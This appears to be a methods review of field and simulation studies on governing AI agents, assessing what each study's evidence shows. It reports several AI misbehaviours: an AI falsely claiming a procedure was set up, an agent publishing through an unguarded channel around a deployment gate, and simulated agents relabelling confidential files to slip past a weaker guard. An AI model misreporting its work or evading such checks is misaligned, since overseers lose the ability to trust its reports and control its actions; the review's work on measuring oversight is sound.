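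### Applying the rules to the earlier runs

Deng already has the data for a fairer comparison. The records of the 101 earlier runs list their steps in order, so a program can do silent running after the fact by applying the final rules to them and marking where each warning would have appeared. Deng can then compare runs that triggered a rule with Governor to earlier runs that would have triggered one.

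*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021; a different Deng, at Airbnb) describes the same comparison for randomised tests of websites. It estimates the effect among people who reached the changed feature, or would have reached it, and multiplies that by the share of people who do, to get the average effect on everyone. If only 5 per cent reach the feature, this cuts the variance of the estimate roughly twentyfold, because the other 95 per cent contribute only noise. Governor's rules fired in 78 per cent of runs, so the gain in precision would be small, and the main benefit here is a comparison without immortal time.

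Either of these invented splits would fit the published total of 89 successes in 101 earlier runs:

| | Runs that trigger a rule | Runs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| With Governor (actual) | 96.4% of 193 | 86.8% of 53 |
| Before Governor, if most failures came late | 87.5% of 80 | 90.5% of 21 |
| Before Governor, if half came early | 92.5% of 80 | 71.4% of 21 |

If most of the earlier failures came late, success rose by 9 points in runs that got warnings and fell slightly in runs that didn't. That is roughly the pattern a useful rule engine would produce. If half of them came early, success rose by only 4 points in runs with warnings and by 15 in runs without them. Something other than the warnings would then have to explain much of the improvement.

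The comparison should use only the first trigger in each run, because a warning can change whether later rules fire. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states the underlying assumption that being treated doesn't affect whether somebody triggers. The assumption is reasonable for the first trigger, unless the agent has saved a lesson from a warning in an earlier run.

The comparison is also biased in Governor's favour, because Deng built the rules from 92 runs recorded before Governor started, many of them probably among the same 101, and chose the thresholds that best separated successes from failures. The final rules will therefore tend to single out earlier runs that happened to fail. Later runs without Governor would be a better comparison, but there aren't any. Even with perfect matching, this would still be a before-and-after study, so the weekend, the agent's learning and possibly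 a change of model could still affect the result.

### A randomised version

A small change to Governor's code would deal with most of these problems. The first time a rule fires in a run, the program would randomly assign the run to one of two groups with equal probability. Agents in one group would see that warning and any later ones, while in the other group Governor would only log them. Every run in both groups would have lasted long enough to trigger a rule, so there would be no immortal time. A model update or a busy Friday would affect both groups. Runs from the same project would usually be split between the groups, so clustering would be a much smaller problem than in the original comparison.

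Each coin toss should apply to the rest of the run, since one warning can affect every step that follows. Governor's automatic adjustments should be off, and one version of its rules should be fixed in advance. The agent's memory should be read-only, or lessons from runs with warnings will carry over into runs without them. This means testing DunCrew without learning, which is a real limitation because learning is its selling point. Someone who can't see the coin tosses should judge whether each run succeeded, and abandoned runs should stay in the group they were assigned to.

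Any interruption might help a stuck agent, regardless of its content. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, controls for this by comparing a helpful message with a placebo message in runs that start from the same conditions. It also records separately whether each run reached the point where the message was due and whether the message arrived. Governor could add a third group that receives a neutral message of similar length, such as a reminder to continue with the task. If the neutral message works as well as the warning, the warning's detailed advice is unnecessary.

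Suppose warnings halve the failure rate among runs that trigger a rule, from 8 to 4 per cent. A trial would need about 550 runs per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, according to the formula for comparing two proportions. At the study's pace of 48 such runs a day, a two-group trial would take just over three weeks, and a third group receiving the neutral message would add about 11 days. A saving in tokens as large as the one Deng reports would probably be detectable much sooner, because every run provides a measurement of token use, not just the few that fail.

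This trial would estimate only the direct effect of the warnings. Runs rose from 25 to 62 a day, so having Governor may also lead the user to delegate more. To test that, the user would have to switch Governor on or off at random for weeks at a time. Even the two-group trial would take about 20 weeks at ten tasks a day.

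## What other field studies of agent governance can and cannot show

Few people have studied governance mechanisms (the rules, checks and records that keep agents under control) on agents doing real work, as Deng did with Governor. Most of these studies followed a single project, usually one the researchers ran themselves, and several report large improvements. The things they counted usually did change, but were often only indirectly related to actual harm. The operator, the agents or the work also usually changed in the same weeks, so the improvements may have had other causes.

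### When rules replace requests for approval

Ghadamian studied one operator who had been building software with coding agents in nine repositories since September 2025. At first the agents asked the operator for approval. In the five weeks from 15 February 2026, they sent 198 requests for a decision, 109 of them about deployments, and 60 per cent expired before the operator decided. The operator then wrote the rules down as 44 constraints, which a program checked before an agent could deploy. From 22 March to 24 June, the program automatically allowed 2,090 of 2,121 requests to push code towards the live products. Agents sent the operator only 26 requests in that time, 17 of them about deployments.

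Ghadamian reports that demand for the operator's decisions fell by 90 per cent. The number of requests fell by 87 per cent, but the later period was almost three times as long, so the weekly rate fell by 95 per cent, from about 40 to 2. The paper's public listing has an abstract but no download, so outsiders can't check how the 90 per cent was calculated.

Fewer requests would have reached a person even if the gate had allowed every push, because the gate was answering requests that used to go to a person. The fall shows that the gate rerouted decisions, but not that deployments became safer. The abstract gives no count of harmful deployments or rollbacks in either period.

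The gate may have made oversight stricter or looser, depending on what happened to requests that expired under the old system. If an agent could not deploy without an answer, at most 40 of every 100 requests went ahead then, while the gate lets through 98 or 99. If agents deployed anyway once a request expired, 60 of every 100 went ahead without review, and a program now checks every request. Escalations would fall by the same amount in both cases.

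The amount of work is also uncertain. Agents made about 22 deployment requests a week before the gate and 156 push requests a week with it, but these counts may not be comparable, because one earlier request may have covered several pushes. If agents were deploying seven times as often, the harmful share of deployments would have to fall by about 86 per cent to keep the number of incidents level.

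As Ghadamian acknowledges, "the regime and the operator's behaviour changed together". An operator with an overflowing queue might have told the agents to stop asking about routine matters even without a gate. The overflow may also have been a temporary peak, so that regression to the mean would account for part of the fall. Staggering the starts across the nine repositories would not have helped much, since the same person ran them all.

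The operator decided 79 of the 198 old requests. An easy test would be to apply the 44 constraints to those 79 and compare the answers with the operator's. If the constraints would have allowed deployments that the operator refused, the gate is laxer than the operator was. An auditor could then judge a random sample of deployments from both periods without knowing their dates.

That sample should come from the server's records. The gate ran on the user's side with no protection on the server, so it restricted only people and agents whose software ran the check. Nobody used the formal override, perhaps because nobody needed it or perhaps because it was easier to go around the gate. In one case, an agent published to an external channel through a tool that had no blocking mechanism, and the system detected this but did not prevent it.

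Counts of oversight activity can also fall because people write less down. Alzahrani (2026), in *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, tracked an agent that helped one academic for ten months. A program counted sections of the project's notes that contained governance words such as "failed" or "verification". These fell from 9.26 per active day before late May to 2.45 afterwards. But the total number of sections also fell, from about 15 per active day to 5.5, which accounts for most of the drop. Alzahrani warns that note-taking habits and the mix of work can affect the count.

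### A failure that stopped appearing

A count of actual failures is closer to what a company wants to know. *Written by AI, Managed by AI* (Zhang and Song, 2026) describes a month-long project in which one person (the "Owner") rebuilt a task-sharing app over 391 sessions with AI agents. The agents had invented an elaborate system of codes for tasks and rules, and increasingly reasoned about the codes instead of checking the files. In session 215, the AI "chief of staff" reported that a new procedure was in place, but the Owner searched the files and found that the AI had never set it up. Zhang and Song call this kind of failure "Index Sickness".

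The Owner then reorganised the AI's files. A short file now holds only the current purpose, method and resources, and the AI overwrites it after each task. A separate log keeps the history, but the AI doesn't load it when it starts a new task. The AI's standing instructions shrank from 308 lines to about 80. These changes affect what the AI reads and add no check on what it does, but they are as hard to evaluate as a gate.

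| | Sessions 136–214 | Sessions 253–395 |
|---|---|---|
| Session files examined | 57 | 38 |
| Corrections by the Owner | 45 | 20 |
| Of these, for Index Sickness | 9 | 0 |

At the old rate, the later files would have contained 9/57 × 38 = 6 cases. If the rate had not changed, each of the nine cases had a 57/95, or 60 per cent, chance of falling in the earlier files. The probability that all nine did so is

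$$0.6^9 \approx 0.01$$

so chance is an unlikely explanation. This does assume that the cases were independent, whereas one muddled document can cause several failures. If the nine cases came from only three underlying problems, the probability is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Zhang and Song could check this by grouping the cases by cause.

The paper also reports that the failure did not recur in about 150 later sessions, but the detailed count covers only 38 files from that period. For the rest, the claim relies on summary logs and on the Owner not having run into the problem.

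Zhang and Song acknowledge that they can't strictly rule out learning by the Owner and the AI, but they give several arguments against it. One is that learning might reduce corrections in general but would not eliminate one particular failure, Index Sickness. The figures fit this argument, because without the nine cases of Index Sickness, corrections fell only from 0.63 to 0.53 per file, which could easily be chance. Something specific to Index Sickness therefore probably changed. But the Owner had just diagnosed this exact failure, and people tend to guard against a fault they have diagnosed. The Owner could have banned the codes without reorganising any files. The diagnosis would then be a confounder, because it would have led to both the redesign and the improvement.

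Zhang and Song also argue that the improvement was abrupt, while learning is gradual. However, their comparison leaves out sessions 215 to 252, so it can't show how abrupt the change was. Problems continued in those sessions: they list a failure in session 221, and in session 227 the Owner complained that the AI was again building a system of symbols and getting carried away with it. If the chance of a failure had fallen by 10 per cent with every session from session 215, it would have been less than 2 per cent of its original level by session 253. The expected number of failures in all the remaining sessions would then have been about 0.03. A comparison that left out the sessions in between would make even this gradual decline look abrupt.

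Learning can also be fast, as it was in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues after a single round of feedback.

Zhang and Song's best evidence is an earlier clean-up that failed. Around sessions 136 to 141, the Owner cut the project's rules from about 1,100 lines to 480, yet Index Sickness continued for some 80 sessions. This suggests that tidying and shortening the rules was not enough. It doesn't rule out an effect of learning from the failures in sessions 204 to 221, because those happened after the clean-up.

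The work was also changing. By about session 222 the project had finished its architectural design and moved into intensive development, and most later sessions are titled "Development". The failure in session 215 was about the AI's own procedures, and an AI that spends its time writing code has fewer opportunities to announce a procedure that doesn't exist.

The Owner may also have checked less. Later messages were often as short as "Continue", which Zhang and Song take as a sign that the AI no longer needed correcting. But the Owner discovered the failure in session 215 only by searching the files, and someone who has come to trust the AI may stop searching. To test whether the failures had stopped or were just going unnoticed, a program could compare every later claim of completed work with the files as they stood at the time.

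Replay could then test the new file layout itself. The AI rebuilt its knowledge of the project from files at the start of each session, so researchers could restore two copies of the project as it was at session 214, one with the old layout and one with the new. They would give both copies the same requests several times and count the false claims of completion. The Owner's learning could not affect the difference between the two counts. Someone other than Zhang should run the test, since Zhang was the Owner and both designed and evaluated the layout.

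### Complaints and scores on fixed cases

One field study did test successive versions of an agent on the same cases. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical consultations and turns them into entries in the patient's electronic health record. Its developer, Canvas Medical, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The company collects comments from clinicians, monitors faults and costs, and tests changes before releasing them.

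Clinicians sent 107 comments about Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6 per cent in September to 30.0 per cent in December, while the share with positive remarks rose from 14.3 to 45.0 per cent. Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that their process improves the agent.

These are shares of comments, so they can change without any change in the number of errors. For example, 11 errors and 3 other comments in September would put the share of errors at 78.6 per cent, while 11 errors and 26 other comments in December would put it at 30 per cent. The published percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Even with so few comments, a shift this large would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.01), unless one or two clinicians sent most of them.

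A change in who commented, or why, could still explain it. Annoyed clinicians may stop using the agent or stop reporting its mistakes, leaving mostly enthusiasts to comment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their early adopters may include too many people keen to give feedback. They note that comments kept arriving, but these may not have come from the same people. Clinicians also learned how to use the agent. Staff dealt with seven of the complaints by explaining how it worked, without changing it. Any resulting fall in complaints is part of the total effect of the company's process, but doesn't reflect an improvement in Hyperscribe itself.

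The tests on fixed cases avoid these problems. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, of which 736 were real consultations. Each version of Hyperscribe produced ten notes per case, and the same AI scorer scored them against the guides. Since neither the cases nor the scoring method changed between versions, easier patients or more lenient reviewers can't explain the gain of about 11 points.

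| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured output | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection of instructions by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came when the company switched to newer models. The three engineering changes before the switch left the median slightly lower, although the last of them may have improved the worst notes. Shah and colleagues also conclude that the models mattered more than the prompts or the output format. The gain is weak evidence that the company's governance process helped, because the company would probably have adopted newer models without it. Testing each version before release helps mainly when it stops a bad one,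 and none of these versions scored much worse than the one before it.

Testing the old prompts with the new models would help separate the contributions of the prompts and the models. If each version kept the earlier changes, the company already has scores for the other three combinations. Shah and colleagues put the cost of testing a version at about $3,600. If the old prompts with the new models also scored about 95 per cent, the engineering changes would have added little that the scores can measure.

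The scoring guides may also favour the newer versions. Clinicians wrote the guides after reading three to five notes from different versions and choosing the best and worst. If the best notes tended to come from newer versions, notes may score higher for resembling those versions' usual output.

The complaints and the scores measure partly different things, so they confirm each other less well than they seem to. For example, clinicians complained that they could not stop a recording while it was paused. The company redesigned the controls, which could reduce complaints but could not affect a score based on written notes. Fixed cases also can't show whether clinicians proofread less carefully as the notes improve. The company could learn more by giving new versions to randomly chosen practices first, counting error reports per 1,000 consultations, and having clinicians check a random sample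 of notes without knowing which version wrote them.

### Records of how controls work

Some field studies describe how controls come about, or what they do when something goes wrong, without trying to measure an effect. In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) followed a co-author for 12 weeks while he built a system that makes teaching documents accessible to disabled people. He read almost none of the code his agents wrote. When a kind of failure kept recurring, he either redesigned the software to make it impossible or added an automatic check. For instance, agents kept breaking project rules that nobody had told them about, so he built a tool that finds the rules for the files an agent is about to edit and adds them to the agent's instructions.

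The study draws on 88 field notes and the project's full history, and catalogues 41 of these mechanisms. The tests, checks and other supporting material grew to 2.75 times the size of the product's own code. The study is good evidence of how failures can lead to new controls, which a before-and-after comparison would not reveal. But the engineer accepted any work that showed no sign of failure, so nobody knows how many errors both he and his checks missed. He made faster initial progress on two later projects using the same lessons, but by then he had also had 12 weeks of practice.

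Davis and colleagues make predictions but do not report effect sizes. One prediction is that as agents write code faster, human reviewers will miss more defects, while automatic controls will keep up. Other teams could test this by auditing random samples of code checked each way.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a much more complete log. Helwig worked with a coding agent on one research project for eight months and built a memory system for it. From 2 July 2026, the system recorded every run of the small programs that maintain this memory. Of 78,933 runs, 85 failed, 84 of them in the first three weeks. Most kinds of failure stopped after a fix aimed at their cause, and they stopped on different dates, so the fixes very likely had some effect. One kind stopped without a fix, which Helwig attributes to luck.

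It is less clear whether the memory system improved the agent's work. The system is supposed to warn when somebody is about to rebuild something that already exists. Over ten days it gave no warnings on the 54 prompts that didn't ask the agent to build, investigate or decide anything. It is designed not to search its memory on such prompts, so this result shows only that the filter worked. It gave warnings on 3 of the other 14 prompts. Helwig judged all three relevant, though two appeared in automatic messages that nobody needed to act on.

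Helwig acknowledges that the records can't show how much repeated work the warnings prevented, and that newer models, better tools and the operator's learning could all have improved the project. To test the warnings' effect, Helwig has published a plan to turn them off for 14 days, log when they would have appeared, and compare the results with the previous 14 days. If at least five warnings are suppressed and nobody starts to rebuild anything, Helwig will count that as evidence against the warnings. At the rate in the ten-day record, only about four would be suppressed in 14 days, although those ten days were unusually quiet. Choosing at random in each session whether to show the warnings would be a better test.

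*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design-software company where agents hand work to each other through written records instead of conversations. Each approval covers only one exact version of the code. The study examined 50 records on 26 work items, all created within three days. Five changes reached the final check before a test release, where three went ahead and two stopped. In one case, somebody changed the code after approval, and the system rejected the old approval and the old test results.

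One such refusal shows that the mechanism can work, but gives very little evidence of how often it does. With one success in one attempt, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Pang and colleagues don't claim that their method makes agents safer in general or more productive. They suggest creating faults, such as late changes to approved code, to measure how reliably the system catches them.

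### Clean comparisons without operators

Simulations make it much easier to attribute an effect to a mechanism. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, ran 5,280 simulated episodes. In the main experiment, a planning agent holds a confidential file and can give the job to a specialist in its own organisation or to a better one outside. It needs approval to send the file outside unless the rules for that file allow it to remove the sensitive parts first. Abdullah X ran the same 96 scenarios with four models under each of six sets of rules. A program could recreate each scenario exactly, so there was no need to assign scenarios to rules at random.

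| Rules | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 46 of 384 |
| Brief written rule | 27 of 384 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 of 384 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 of 384 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 of 384 |
| Guard that checks the original permission and later authorised changes | 0 of 384 |

The two guards are programs that can block an action. All 22 violations under the weaker guard happened in scenarios where the agent could relabel or otherwise transform the file so that its current permission appeared to allow sharing. In those 96 scenario-and-model pairs, the weaker guard allowed 22 violations and the stronger one allowed none. If the guards were equally good, the probability that all 22 differences would favour the same guard is

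$$2\times 0.5^{22} \approx 0.0000005$$

so there is little doubt that the choice of guard made the difference.

The simulation also shows why a field study that counts only violations can miss how a mechanism works. The detailed written rule and the stronger guard both ended with no violations, but agents attempted violations only under the guard, in 51 episodes. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the agents still went on to finish the job properly.

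DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations under the weaker guard, and two of the other three models had none. A company that replaced DeepSeek in the same week it installed the stronger guard could not tell whether the new model or the new guard had reduced violations. In the simulation, Abdullah X could keep the model fixed while changing the guard, which few field studies have done.

But the simulation contains no human operators, so nobody hands over more confidential files because the guard seems reliable, stops reading what the agents do, or switches the guard off. The experimenter chose the number of tasks and how tempting the forbidden route was. The comparison therefore estimates the direct effect of each guard on a fixed workload. In a real company, operators who trusted the guard might let agents use confidential files with tools the guard doesn't cover. The agent in Ghadamian's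 study similarly published through a channel with no block.

### Which claims the evidence supports

A study of governance can support five kinds of claim. *Feasibility* means that somebody kept a governance measure running. Evidence of *mechanism* shows how the measure works, as when a log records a refusal and what the agent did next. An *association* is a difference in some outcome that accompanies the measure, and a *causal effect* is a difference from what would have happened without it. *Generality* means that the effect would recur with other people, agents and work.

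A study can provide strong evidence for one kind of claim but not for others. Davis and colleagues document a mechanism in detail but measure no outcome, while Zhang and Song report a striking association but their explanation of the mechanism is untested. Several encouraging case studies also don't show that a result generalises. People are more likely to write a paper about a governance system that seemed to work than about one they abandoned, so a series of favourable reports could appear even if the systems were useless.

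| Study | Feasibility | Mechanism | Association | Causal effect | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghadamian | Yes | Rules answered routine requests | Fewer decisions for the operator | Not shown | One operator |
| Alzahrani | Yes | Not tested | Fewer notes about governance | Not shown | One academic |
| Zhang and Song | Yes | Plausible but untested | One kind of failure disappeared | Not shown | One project |
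| Shah and colleagues | Yes | Complaints led to specific fixes | Smaller share of error reports | Newer versions scored higher on fixed cases; governance's share unknown | One product |
| Davis and colleagues | Yes | Failures led to new controls | Not measured | Not shown | One expert engineer |
| Helwig | Yes | Fixes ended particular faults | Fewer faults in the memory system | Not shown for the agent's work | One project |
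| Pang and colleagues | Yes | System refused one outdated approval | Not measured | Not shown | One company |
| Abdullah X | In simulation only | Logs show attempts, blocks and recoveries | Fewer violations under some rules | Yes, for simulated tasks | Four models in the main experiment, no operators |
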